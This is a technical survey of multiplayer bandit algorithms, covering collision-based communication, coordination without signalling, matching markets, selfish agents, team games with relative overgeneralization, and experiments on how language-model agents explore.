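Agents that cannot see conflicts can still learn the ranking of the arms by choosing at random. While all agents do this, conflicts multiply every arm's average reward by the same factor. With four agents and ten arms, agents observe a mean of 0.9 as about 0.66 and a mean of 0.5 as about 0.36, so the order is unchanged. Lugosi and Mehrabian (2018) use this fact in *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information*. Their agents keep choosing at random even if they finish early, because stopping would distort the others' estimates. When the agents later search for separate arms, a positive reward proves that an agent is alone on its arm.

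### Conflicts as messages

Agents that can see conflicts can also use them to send information. In Boursier and Perchet's SIC-MMAB, agents first find separate arms by Musical Chairs and then work out their ranks. To do this, an agent on arm k stays there for 2k rounds and then moves up one arm per round, so agents that started on arms k and k′ meet exactly once, in round k + k′.

Suppose three agents are on arms 2, 5 and 7. The agent from arm 2 moves first and conflicts with the others in rounds 7 and 9, and the agents from arms 5 and 7 conflict in round 12. Each agent counts two conflicts, so it knows there are three agents. Its rank is one more than the number of conflicts it had while waiting, so the agents from arms 2, 5 and 7 get ranks 1, 2 and 3.

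After that, the agents alternate between exploring and reporting. To send a 1, the sender joins the receiver on the receiver's arm and causes a conflict. To send a 0, it stays on its own arm. If rewards are 0 or 1, an agent that has tried an arm 1,023 times can report its number of successes in ten rounds. Message length grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so the reward lost to reporting eventually becomes small compared with the reward lost to exploring. The agents pool all their results, drop arms clearly outside the best N, and settle on arms clearly among them.

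This brings regret within a constant factor of the planner's. The result contradicted two published proofs that agents without a planner must have about N times the planner's regret. Boursier and Perchet traced the error to the assumption that a conflict carries no useful information. The lower bound is correct for protocols that ignore conflicts, such as the fixed-rank protocols above.

Proutiere and Wang (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits*, removed the remaining constant factor with DPE (called DPE1 in later versions), a method in which one agent, the leader, does all the exploring.

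1. The agents find separate arms and work out ranks using conflicts. The agent with rank 1 becomes the leader.
2. The leader keeps a list of the N arms with the highest averages in its own data, and all agents rotate through this list.
3. When the leader reaches the listed arm with the lowest average, it plays that arm half the time. The rest of the time, it tries an unlisted arm whose upper confidence bound exceeds that average, if there is one.
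4. When the list changes, the leader signals to each follower through conflicts which arm leaves and which replaces it. With three agents and five arms, this takes 18 rounds and six conflicts.

Telling 0.6 from 0.5 takes a certain number of tries of the worse arm, no matter which agent makes them. The leader makes only that many, so the group loses no more than the planner would. The leader never sees the followers' results, but this does no harm in the long run because the leader samples the listed arms often itself. The expected number of list changes stays bounded however long the run is, so communicating does not affect long-run regret.

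However, the leader bears the whole loss from exploring. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that achieves near-optimal regret for each agent as well as for the group, with communication that grows only as log log T.

If agents see only their rewards, a single zero could come from a collision or from a poor arm, so agents have to keep colliding for about (ln T)/μ rounds on an arm with mean μ to make the signal unmistakable. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021) has the agents first agree on one good arm and send all messages there. Each collision on a better arm loses more reward, but proportionally fewer collisions are needed, so the reward lost per bit no longer depends on how poor the other arms are.

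### Objections to these schemes

Boursier and Perchet describe their method as "hacking" the model. Engineers forbid the devices to communicate because communication uses energy and time, but under this protocol the devices communicate anyway, by destroying transmissions. Boursier and Perchet conclude that the model is too simple, since nobody would want to build its best solutions.

Reporting can also take up much of a run of realistic length. With ten agents and 20 arms, the SIC-MMAB exploration phase that brings each agent to 1,023 tries per arm lasts 10,240 rounds, and the reports that follow take 18,000. Six phases later, exploration takes 655,360 rounds and the reports only 28,800, but the devices on the network may change before then.

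The protocol also depends on a common clock, but real devices start and transmit at different times. A receiver that starts counting one round late can read the number 6 as 3.

Several methods drop some of these assumptions. Rosenski and colleagues restart Musical Chairs at regular intervals, which gives regret of order √(xT) if x agents enter or leave in total, but the agents still need a shared clock to know when to restart. Boursier and Perchet also propose a method for agents that arrive at different times, have no common clock and see only their own rewards. Each agent samples at random until one arm is clearly the best of those still free, then takes that arm as soon as it gets a positive reward there. It treats an arm as occupied after a long enough run of zero rewards. This method's regret is logarithmic, but only if no agent leaves before the end.

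*Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) also lets agents leave. An agent may then avoid an arm after its user has left, or explore an arm that another agent now occupies, and the proof bounds the regret from each mistake.

### Avoiding conflicts altogether

Agents with no way to signal can achieve near-optimal regret without colliding if they sometimes accept a worse arm. Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, showed this for two agents sharing three arms. The agents agree beforehand on a rule for choosing arms. Each then estimates the arms' means from its own results and uses the rule to pick an arm based on those estimates.

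Alice's and Bob's estimates always differ slightly. If B and C are nearly tied for second place, Alice may think the best pair is A and C while Bob thinks it is A and B. To avoid a conflict, the same agent must hold A under both beliefs. The same reasoning applies to any two pairs, since they always share one arm.

No fixed rule can do this if the agents always play the pair that looks best. Suppose Bob holds A in both AC and AB, so Alice holds C in AC and B in AB. The pair BC shares B with AB and C with AC, so Alice would have to hold both B and C there, but she can hold only one.

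Bubeck and Budzinski solve this by letting the agents swap arms inside one of the regions. They cut the region where A and B look best in two, with a narrow strip around the cut.

| What the estimates suggest | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and C are best | C | A |
| A and B are best, on the near side of the cut | B | A |
| A and B are best, first half of the strip | C | A |
| A and B are best, second half of the strip | C | B |
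| A and B are best, on the far side of the cut | A | B |
| B and C are best | C | B |

The rows form a circle, with the last next to the first. With high probability, the agents' estimates put them in the same row or in adjacent rows, and no two adjacent rows give Alice and Bob the same arm. However, Alice takes C inside the strip, although both agents believe it is the worst arm.

If the cut were always in the same place, the true means might lie exactly on it, and Alice would take C forever. The agents therefore use a shared random number to place the cut before the first round. The strip narrows as the estimates improve, with a width of order √((ln T)/t) in round t. If the three means are about r apart, the chance that the strip covers them is proportional to its width divided by r, and the loss when it does is proportional to r. The r cancels, so the expected loss per round is proportional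 to the width, and summing over T rounds gives a regret of order √(T ln T).

This bound holds for every set of means, whereas the logarithmic bounds of DPE and similar methods contain a constant that grows without limit as the means of the N-th best arm and the next get closer. But Bubeck and Budzinski's bound is 2²⁰·√(T ln T), which is uninformative for about the first eight trillion rounds because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

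*Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) extended the method to any number of agents and arms. Each agent sorts the arms by its estimates and splits them repeatedly at a large gap until it knows which arms are the best N. If a split is too close to call, the agent stops there. Each stopping point has an assignment of agents to arms, called a "colour", and the assignments at neighbouring points never conflict. Random thresholds for the splits replace the random cut. The agents avoid all conflicts with probability at least 1 − 1/T, but the regret bound is proportional to N·K^(11/2), and K^(11/2) is about 316,000 for ten arms.

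### Agents that prefer different arms

Radios in different places may receive the same channel with different quality. Finding the N best arms is then not enough, because the total reward also depends on which agent gets which arm. Suppose agent 1 averages 0.9 on arm A and 0.8 on arm B, while agent 2 averages 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. The group averages 1.7 if agent 1 gets B and agent 2 gets A, but 1.0 if they swap.

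*Game of Thrones* (Bistritz and Leshem, 2018) gives a method for spreading agents across arms without letting them see one another's choices or rewards. In each stage, agents first estimate their own mean reward from each arm by sampling at random, then search for the best assignment of agents to arms. Each agent then stays on one arm for a period that doubles with each stage.

In the search, every agent is either content or discontent. A content agent stays on its arm except for rare experiments. A discontent agent picks arms at random. After an experiment, a conflict or a random pick, an agent whose estimated reward is u becomes content on its current arm with probability

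(u/u_max) · ε^(u_max − u),

where u_max is its estimate for its favorite arm and ε is a small number. Otherwise it becomes discontent. An agent that has just collided has u = 0, so it always becomes discontent.

In the example with ε = 0.01, if discontent agents land on different arms with agent 2 on A, agent 2 always becomes content and agent 1 does so with probability 0.89 × 0.63, or 0.56. If the arms are swapped, agent 1 always becomes content, but agent 2 does so with probability only 0.11 × 0.025, or 0.003. The agents are therefore far more likely to settle on the better assignment. Experiments that cause conflicts occasionally make both agents discontent, which lets them leave a bad assignment.

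Bistritz and Leshem prove that, for small enough ε, the agents spend more than half of the search in the best assignment, so each agent can find its arm by checking which one it played most often. A run of T rounds has only about log₂ T stages, and the first two parts of each are short, so total regret grows just faster than ln T. But the search can take very long with many agents, and the right ε depends on the unknown gap between the best assignment and the next best. If the agents can see conflicts, they can instead send each other their estimates as bits and compute the best assignment directly. In BEACON, a version described in Boursier and Perchet's survey, agents keep the average message short by sending only the change in each estimate since the last report.

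### Matching markets

*Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) studies markets where both sides have preferences, such as a labor market in which employers are the agents and workers are the arms. If several agents choose the same arm, the one the arm prefers most gets the reward and the others get nothing. Agents do not know the arms' preferences at the start, and they have to learn their own from the rewards they receive.

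The goal is a stable matching, in which no agent and arm both prefer each other to their current partners. The Gale–Shapley algorithm finds one when all preferences are known. Each agent proposes to its favorite arm, each arm keeps the best proposal so far, and rejected agents propose to the next arm on their lists. This gives every agent the best arm it could have in any stable matching.

Liu and colleagues first have a platform that knows the arms' preferences rotate the agents through all arms for a fixed time and then run Gale–Shapley on the agents' estimates. This gives logarithmic regret, but the platform must know the smallest gap that matters, and one agent's uncertainty can harm another. Suppose agent 1 averages a reward of 0.51 on A and 0.50 on B, agent 2 averages 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, and both arms prefer agent 1. If agent 1 wrongly concludes that B is better, it loses only 0.01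 per round, but agent 2 has to take A and loses 0.8.

The platform can instead match agents in every round according to their upper confidence bounds. Nobody needs to know the gap. Each agent's regret is logarithmic compared with its worst stable partner, but can still be linear compared with its best.

*Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Liu et al., 2020) also does without the platform. Agents see who won each arm in the previous round, and they need to know how the arms rank them. Each agent considers only the arms that do not rank their last winner above it, and takes the one with the highest upper confidence bound. At random times it repeats its last choice instead, because agents that all moved at once could keep switching in a cycle. If every agent ranks the arms correctly, some sequence of at most N⁴ moves leads to a stable matching, and the agents follow it by chance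 with positive probability. That probability may be tiny, since three agents may need 81 moves, and if each happens with probability 1/2, the chance of the whole sequence is about 4 in 10²⁵. The proven regret bound grows as ln² T, with a factor exponential in the number of agents. Boursier and Perchet note that this factor disappears if all arms rank the agents in the same order.

### Entangled photons

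Physicists have used entangled photons to coordinate agents. In *Entangled-photon decision maker* (2018), two agents choose between two arms by each measuring the polarization of one photon from an entangled pair. One result means arm A and the other arm B. When both agents measure along the same direction, a suitable pair always gives opposite results, and each agent gets each result half the time. The experiment showed that the agents could avoid conflicts and share the rewards equally. In the previous section's example with means of 0.9 and 0.3, each agent would average 0.6, the same as by taking turns.

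Ordinary shared randomness achieves the same. The agents can agree on a list of coin tosses, with agent 1 taking A on heads and B on tails and agent 2 doing the opposite. *Entangled and correlated photon mixed strategy for social decision making* (2020) reports that single photons and correlated pairs cannot resolve conflicts, but this limit applies to those light sources, not to a shared list. Two agents with two arms always do best by using both, so the group also has nothing to learn here.

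In the 2018 experiment, an agent could also cheat to gain an unfair share with classical pairs of fixed polarization, but not with entangled pairs. Still, an agent can ignore the photon and choose A, just as it can ignore a coin. In the same example, an agent assigned to B gains by moving to A if agents on the same arm split the reward, but not if they all lose it. *Entangled N-photon states for fair and optimal social decision making* (2020) extends the scheme to more players.

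### Selfish agents

Apart from the platform in the matching market, all the protocols so far that learn the arms' means assume that agents follow the protocol. *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) considers the case where one agent may deviate to earn more for itself. Musical Chairs is easy to exploit because an agent can cheat to get the best arm and then keep it forever. In SIC-MMAB, an agent can report false results to keep others away from a good arm.

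If agents can observe an arm's quality even during a conflict, a simple protocol limits what a selfish agent can gain by cheating to an amount that grows with ln T. Without sending messages, the agents estimate N, draw ranks by Musical Chairs and rotate through the N best arms, so cheating to get a particular rank isn't worthwhile.

Messages need more protection because a saboteur can turn a 0 into a 1 by causing a conflict, though it cannot turn a 1 into a 0. The receiver therefore repeats each message back to the sender. If a saboteur has changed 1001 to 1101, it cannot change the reply back to 1001, so the sender notices. The agents also use two leaders, who must agree, and discard the highest and lowest reports for each arm.

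The agents cannot tell who cheated, so they punish everybody for the rest of the run by choosing arms at random, better arms more often. For example, with three agents and three arms with means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, two agents can limit the third to at most about 0.27 per round on any arm by choosing the arms with probabilities of at least 0.46, 0.33 and 0.06. The third agent would get 0.6 if everyone followed the protocol. With this threat, group regret stays close to the planner's. A faulty device could set off the punishment by accident, and the group would then lose heavily even though nobody had cheated.

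This protection has limits. If agents see only their own rewards, a selfish agent can play the best arm throughout. The others get only zeros there, just as they would if the arm were worthless and there were one fewer agent. Any protocol with low regret in the worthless-arm case must leave the arm alone, so the selfish agent keeps it. When agents prefer different arms, a selfish agent can also pretend that only its favorite has any value. Boursier and Perchet therefore use a weaker benchmark for such groups, in which agents take turns in random order to pick their favorite remaining arm.

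### Rewards that an adversary controls

Most of the methods above also need mean rewards to stay fixed. In the hardest version of the problem, an adversary sets every arm's reward for every round in advance, and regret compares the group with the best fixed set of N arms. Agents see only their own rewards, so the adversary can block all messages on an arm by setting its reward to zero for any number of rounds.

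Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke (2019), in *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, achieved regret over T rounds of order T^(3/4) for two agents and T^(1 − 1/(2N)) for N agents, and conjectured that no method could do better than T^(2/3). Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, disproved this with a method whose regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of agents. For ten agents and a million rounds, ignoring the other factors, T^(1 − 1/(2N)) is about 500,000 and √T is 1,000.

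An adversary who blocks messages also reduces what the group could have earned. Suppose g arms have a positive reward in some round. The group loses at most g by communicating in that round, and the message makes progress with probability at least g/(8NK). The expected loss per step of progress is therefore at most 8NK, whatever g is. If the adversary sets every reward to zero, the message makes no progress, but the group loses nothing.

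The receiver learns only from positive rewards, because a positive reward means the sender was on a different arm. In each round, the sender joins the receiver's arm or stays away depending on whether the sum of a random selection of the message's bits is even or odd. Each positive reward gives the receiver one equation about the message, and enough equations determine it.

Gan also keeps the number of messages small. One agent explores in every round, while the others rarely change arms and need new instructions only about √(NT/K) times. For four agents, ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 630 times, ignoring constants. The agents have a fixed public table of schedules, which the adversary may know. One agent privately picks a row and signals its number to the others, so they do not need shared randomness.

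The agents still need distinct ranks, a common clock and knowledge of N, K and T. The table has on the order of T^(9/2) cells, which is about 3 × 10¹³ for a run of 1,000 rounds. An adversary that reacts to the agents' choices can force linear regret on any protocol without shared randomness, even with two agents, three arms and visible conflicts.

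## Team games where the best action pays only if partners choose it too

A team can settle on a poor joint action (a combination of one action per agent) even when every agent receives the full team reward in every round. Unlike agents that compete for an arm, these agents have no reason to interfere with one another.

A planner who chose for both agents would have little trouble, because two agents with three actions each give it an ordinary bandit with nine arms, one for each joint action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this reduction is correct for a planner but fails for independent learners, because each learner selects only its own action.

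### The climbing game

The standard example is the climbing game of Claus and Boutilier, which researchers still use to test new methods, as in *QSIM* (2026). Agent 1 chooses a column, agent 2 chooses a row, and both receive the reward in that cell.

| | Agent 1: X | Agent 1: Y | Agent 1: Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 2: X | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: Y | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: Z | 0 | 0 | 5 |

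The best outcome is 11, when both choose X. Suppose both agents are independent learners using Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it a small step toward each new reward. They start by choosing at random. Agent 1 averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, from X, −7.7 from Y and 3.7 from Z. Agent 2 averages −6.3 from X, −5.7 from Y and 1.7 from Z. Z is the only action with a positive average for either agent.

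Both agents now choose Z more often, which makes X look even worse, because X pays 11 only when the partner also chooses it. Under Boltzmann exploration, for example, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its estimate of that action's payoff and T is a temperature that sets how random the choices are. If T is 2, a single update on these averages cuts the chance that both choose X from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 8,500.

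The agents then climb partway, which gives the game its name.

1. Both choose Z and earn 5.
2. While agent 1 stays on Z, agent 2 finds that Y pays 6, and switches.
3. Once agent 2 chooses Y in more than five rounds out of six (and Z in the rest), Y is also better than Z for agent 1. It switches, and both earn 7.
4. Neither agent gains by moving alone. If either tries X, both get −30.

Claus and Boutilier observed this path in their simulations. They also proved that, if exploration fades in a suitable way, independent learners in such games almost surely end up at a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

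### Relative overgeneralization and its threshold

This failure is called relative overgeneralization. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the worse one do better against arbitrary choices by the partner.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a simpler example with actions A, B and C. Both agents receive 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If the partner chooses A with probability p, then A earns 3p − 6(1 − p) on average, and B or C earns −6p. A is better when

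3p − 6(1 − p) > −6p, that is, when p > 2/5.

A partner choosing at random picks A only a third of the time, so both agents learn to avoid it. Without C, a random partner would pick A half the time and both agents would find the best outcome. Adding safe actions therefore makes the problem worse.

With two agents, relative overgeneralization needs at least three actions each. Suppose each agent had only two actions, with rewards r for the best joint action, s for the worse equilibrium, and m and n for the two mismatches. Against a random partner, agent 1 would prefer the worse equilibrium's action if r + m < n + s, and agent 2 would if r + n < m + s. Adding these gives r < s, which contradicts r being the best reward. With three agents, two actions can be enough. Suppose the reward for a hunt is 3 if all three agents join, −10 if two do, 0 if one does and 1 if nobody does. Against random partners,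 the average reward is −4.25 for joining and −2.25 for staying out.

In the climbing game, X is agent 1's best action only if agent 2 chooses it often enough. The threshold is 31% of the time if agent 2 otherwise chooses Z, and 77% if it otherwise chooses Y. Moving from the payoff of 5 to the payoff of 7 therefore makes the payoff of 11 harder to reach.

### Why more exploration can make it worse

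In a single-agent bandit, an agent that neglects a good arm can correct this by trying it more often. In these team games, agent 1 can try X a thousand times and still get a bad average, because X does pay badly given how its partner currently plays. The bonus in UCB doesn't address this, because it makes up for having too few results.

A partner's exploration also does harm. Suppose both agents start by choosing Z, use epsilon-greedy with the same fixed ε, and know their average rewards exactly. The joint action they settle on depends on ε.

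| ε | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward when neither explores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.12 | Z | Z | 5 |
| 0.08 to 0.12 | Z | Y | 6 |
| Below 0.08 | Y | Y | 7 |

At ε = 0.1, agent 1 does not move to Y because agent 2 still tries X occasionally, and those rounds give a reward of −30. With less exploration, the agents reach a reward of 7 but no higher. At ε = 0.05, once both agents favor Y, agent 2 chooses Y 58 times for every time it chooses X, so agent 1 averages about −29 when it tries X. If both agents somehow started out choosing X, they would stay there for any ε up to about 0.5.

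The problem is worse in bigger teams because some agent is more likely to be exploring. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, at least one explores in 65% of rounds. Wei and Luke found that agents can also learn the best joint action and then abandon it, because one agent's late exploration causes penalties that make the action look bad to the others.

More elaborate exploration does not necessarily help either. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, 2024) tested two general exploration methods on the climbing game. One adds noise to the learning signal, and the other has the agents commit to a shared random variable. Both earned 7 per round, the same as a standard method without them.

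### Learning about joint actions

An agent that can see its partner's choices can learn a value for each of the nine joint actions. Claus and Boutilier call such an agent a joint-action learner. It also counts how often the partner has chosen each action and uses these frequencies to work out the expected reward of each of its own actions.

This extra knowledge barely improved the results. Against a partner that chooses at random, the joint-action learner values X at 11/3 − 30/3 + 0, or about −6.3, just as the independent learner does. It has learned that 11 is available but still averages over the partner's behavior. Once the pair has settled on Y, the learner's many past observations also make it slow to detect any change in the partner.

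Claus and Boutilier therefore changed how the agents choose actions, testing three rules on the penalty game. In this game, both agents get 10 if they both choose the first action or both choose the third, 2 if they both choose the second, and a penalty of −10 if one chooses the first and the other the third. All other combinations give 0.

- The optimistic rule values each action by its best possible joint reward. The first and third actions then tie at 10, the agents mismatch about half the time, and they do poorly.
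- The weighted rule multiplies that best reward by the estimated chance that the partner will match it. Small differences in past behavior break the tie, and the agents reached 10 every time.
- The combined rule averages the best reward and the ordinary expected reward. It also always reached 10, and lost less on the way.

These were preliminary experiments on one small game. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) makes a similar comparison in a task with many steps, in which two predators hunt two prey on a grid. Learning joint values did not improve coordination when each predator averaged them over its partner's possible moves. When both predators instead took the joint action with the highest value, they caught faster prey in 42% less time on a 5×5 grid, provided that stamina was unlimited. This did not help in any setting on an 8×8 grid, because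 the predators had never tried most of the joint actions. A predator could catch prey alone in this task, so the task tests the use of joint values more than relative overgeneralization.

Joint values also become impractical for large teams, since ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. A common alternative is value factorization, in which the agents learn one value per agent during training, along with a rule for combining them into a team value. Each agent can then act on its own value alone. The early versions require the team value to rise whenever any agent's own value rises. In the simplest version, which adds the values, the best fit to data from random play ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff over the partner's actions. In the climbing game, this leads both agents to Z, as before.

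Later versions give extra weight to the joint action that currently looks best, so the result depends on where training starts. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this using stable points, which are joint actions that training keeps once they become the current choice. They show that one leading method has several suboptimal stable points, and that in another the best joint action may not be stable.

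Their remedy is to repeat the search in rounds. In one of their examples, the three diagonal cells pay 8, 3 and 5, and the other cells pay −12 or 0. Training first settles on the cell that pays 5. The method then subtracts 5 from every reward and replaces negative results with 0. The cell that paid 8 now pays 3, and every other cell pays 0. Because the penalties are gone, the next round finds the best cell.

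Tao and colleagues tested their method on a hunting game with eight predators, where attacking alone brings a penalty. Without the penalty, their method and the existing ones all did well. With a penalty of 5, agents trained with the existing methods stopped attacking and earned about 0, while theirs still succeeded. Their method also struggled in a random game with five agents and eight actions, where only 8 of 32,768 joint actions have a positive reward. It requires each agent to know the team's choice from the previous round, so the agents are no longer independent.

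*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) describes a method that keeps several high-value actions available instead of only the best one, so that the team can switch quickly when its estimates change during training.

### Optimism about partners

Independent learners cannot see joint actions, but they can discount bad results by assuming the partner was exploring. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent remembers only the highest reward each action has given. In the climbing game, these highest rewards are 11, 7 and 6 for agent 1 and 11, 7 and 5 for agent 2, so both choose X. To avoid the mismatches of the penalty game, an agent changes its choice only when it finds a strictly higher reward, so both agents stay with the first good combination they discover.

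Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. The agent uses a large learning rate for rewards above its estimate and a small one for rewards below it. Suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.01 and the partner chooses at random. An estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward steps balance. For X, this means 10 × (11 − Q) = (Q + 30) + (Q − 0), so Q is about 6.7. The same calculation gives agent 1 about 3.3 for Y and 5.4 for Z, so X now looks best to agent 1, as it does to agent 2. With a random partner, X looks best to agent 1 whenever the larger rate is more than seven times the smaller.

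Lenient learning becomes less lenient over time. Wei and Luke give each action a temperature T that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses that action. At their default settings, the agent accepts a result below its estimate with probability 1 − e^(−1/T), which is about 2% at the start, 22% after 500 choices of that action and 95% after 1,000. The agent therefore ignores most low results caused by its partner's early mistakes and ends up learning ordinary averages.

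Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, normally raising the probability of an action that did better than expected and lowering it for one that did worse. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) showed that these methods suffer from relative overgeneralization too. Zhao and colleagues later made them optimistic by replacing every worse-than-expected signal with zero, so a bad round caused by the partner no longer counts against an action. The change takes about one line of code.

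The modified method earned 11 per round in the climbing game, compared with 6 or 7 for the three standard methods. In the penalty game with penalties between 25 and 100, it earned 10 per round, compared with 2 for the others. On 19 larger tasks and matrix games, including a cooperative cooking game and simulated robots in which different agents control different joints, it beat strong alternatives on 13 and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks because it discards part of the data.

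### When rewards are noisy

An optimistic agent attributes every bad result to its partner, but if the reward itself is random, the highest reward may just be luck. Suppose that when both agents choose Y, the reward is 14 or 0 with equal chance, still 7 on average. An agent that remembers only the highest reward for each action now values Y at 14 and X at 11, so the pair settles on Y and averages 4 less per round than it would with X.

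To measure how much this matters, Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times per game, with settings tuned to that game. The table shows how many runs ended with the best policy. The noisy versions of the climbing game have the same average rewards as the original. In the last game, the agents' choices lead at random to different later situations.

| Learning rule | Climbing game | Some rewards noisy | All rewards noisy | Random transitions |
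| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 | 5,337 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 | 2,272 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 | 2,737 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 | 7,332 |

Both permanently optimistic rules solve the plain game every time but fail in most runs when all rewards are noisy. With random transitions, they do worse than ordinary Q-learning. Lenient learning is the most robust because its optimism fades, but this takes many rounds. The optimism also has to last until both agents have found the best action, and how long that takes varies from game to game.

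Neural networks add a further difficulty because they already tend to overestimate values. When Zhao and colleagues ran hysteretic Q-learning with neural networks on the cooking game, the most optimistic setting produced the highest estimates and the worst performance. Their own method avoids this overestimation, but they acknowledge that misleading random rewards can still lead it to a suboptimal result. The method has a setting that makes it less optimistic, but they did not test that setting in noisy games.

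Recent work gives optimism a firmer mathematical basis but does not remove this weakness. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) value an action by the average of e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets the degree of optimism. When β is close to zero, this ranks actions by their average reward, and when β is large, it ranks them by their highest reward. In the climbing game with a random partner, agent 1 ranks X above Z once β exceeds about 0.13.

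In a small grid game, the ordinary version of the method mostly stayed at a safe position, while the optimistic version mostly reached the best one. The gain was small on a task where two agents balance a ball on a table. The optimistic method scored 169.2, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9, and ordinary Q-learning 167.1, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 4.1 over ten runs. The version for independent agents assumes that the environment itself is not random.

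Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption in MaxMax Q-learning, a method for tasks with many steps, where a partner's choice affects what happens next as well as the immediate reward. Each agent learns the range of situations that could follow its action, samples several of them and updates its estimate using the best one. The method often matched or beat earlier ones, but in a random environment the best situation could again be due to luck.

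### Exploring together, easier practice and one-bit signals

Some methods have the agents explore as a team. Suppose that in three rounds agents 1 and 2 choose X and Y, then Y and Z, then Z and X. Each agent has now tried every action, so a novelty bonus computed separately for each agent would disappear. But the team has tried only three of its nine joint actions, and the agents have never both chosen X.

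In *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024) reward the team when the agents' combined observations are new. They measure novelty by how badly one neural network predicts the output of another, fixed network, because the first network predicts better on inputs it has seen often. The bonus helped a value-factorization method that struggled without it on a task designed to cause relative overgeneralization. The approach requires a central learner that has access to every agent's observations during training. Trying all nine joint actions equally often would not be enough for independent learners in the climbing game, because X, the action that pays best when both agents choose it, would still average −6.3.

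Another approach is to lower the penalty at first. With a penalty of k instead of 6 in the game of Zhu and colleagues, the threshold is k/(3 + 2k). This is below 1/3 for any penalty under 3, so agents that start by choosing at random learn to choose A. Once both choose it reliably, the full penalty no longer makes them abandon it. *CURO* (Shi and Liu, 2022) trains agents on easier versions of a task in this way and carries over both the learned values and the stored experience. The designer must be able to change the rewards and know which penalty to lower.

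Agents may also need very little communication. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), the agents try out strategies in phases, and each uses one bit to signal whether it is content, much like the content and discontent agents of Bistritz and Leshem. They then commit to the strategies that most often left everyone content. Rounds spoiled by a partner's exploration do not count against an action, as they do in the averages that mislead independent learners. Regret grows only logarithmically if the best equilibrium is unique. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) extends the approach to repeated games in which the links between agents change and sometimes fail.

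## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent usually learns a task without any change to the model. A program writes the agent's past choices and results into a prompt, the model outputs the next choice, and the program adds the result to the next prompt. These agents can read the rules of the task, so they may reason about it before they have any results of their own. Many of them may also run on the same model, and copies with identical prompts tend to make the same choice even when they cannot see one another.

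### One model and several arms

Researchers first tested single models on ordinary bandit problems. *Can large language models explore in-context?*, the 2024 paper cited earlier, reported good exploration in only one set-up, where GPT-4 reasoned step by step and received a summary of each arm's results instead of the raw history.

Later tests often count suffix failures, a version of lock-in for short runs. *DORA Explorer* (2026) defines a suffix failure as a run in which the model never chooses the best arm in the second half. Even a little exploration usually prevents this. Over 50 rounds, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has ranked two arms in the wrong order would still try the better arm at least once in 92% of runs.

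*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that a model's associations with the names of the arms also bias its exploration, so a model can neglect the better arm even without bad luck. In the paper's initial tests, two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, while Qwen3 with 14 billion did about as well as the version with 32 billion.

### Choosing a partner

An agent that delegates work faces a bandit problem in which the arms are other agents. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a language model pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5. In every round, the prompt listed how often the agent had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. It also included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

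Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs of 50 rounds. UCB, which Choi and colleagues ran for comparison, chose the better peer in most rounds and kept trying the other. In many runs, the language models chose one peer almost every time, and in a good number of those runs they chose the worse peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two, but still often settled on one peer early.

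This pattern looks like lock-in, but a greedy rule is only one possible cause. A model that preferred one label would produce it too. When peer A was right 10% of the time and peer B 50%, Qwen still often chose A in nearly every round. A greedy agent that began with one try of each peer would do the same in only about one run in eight.

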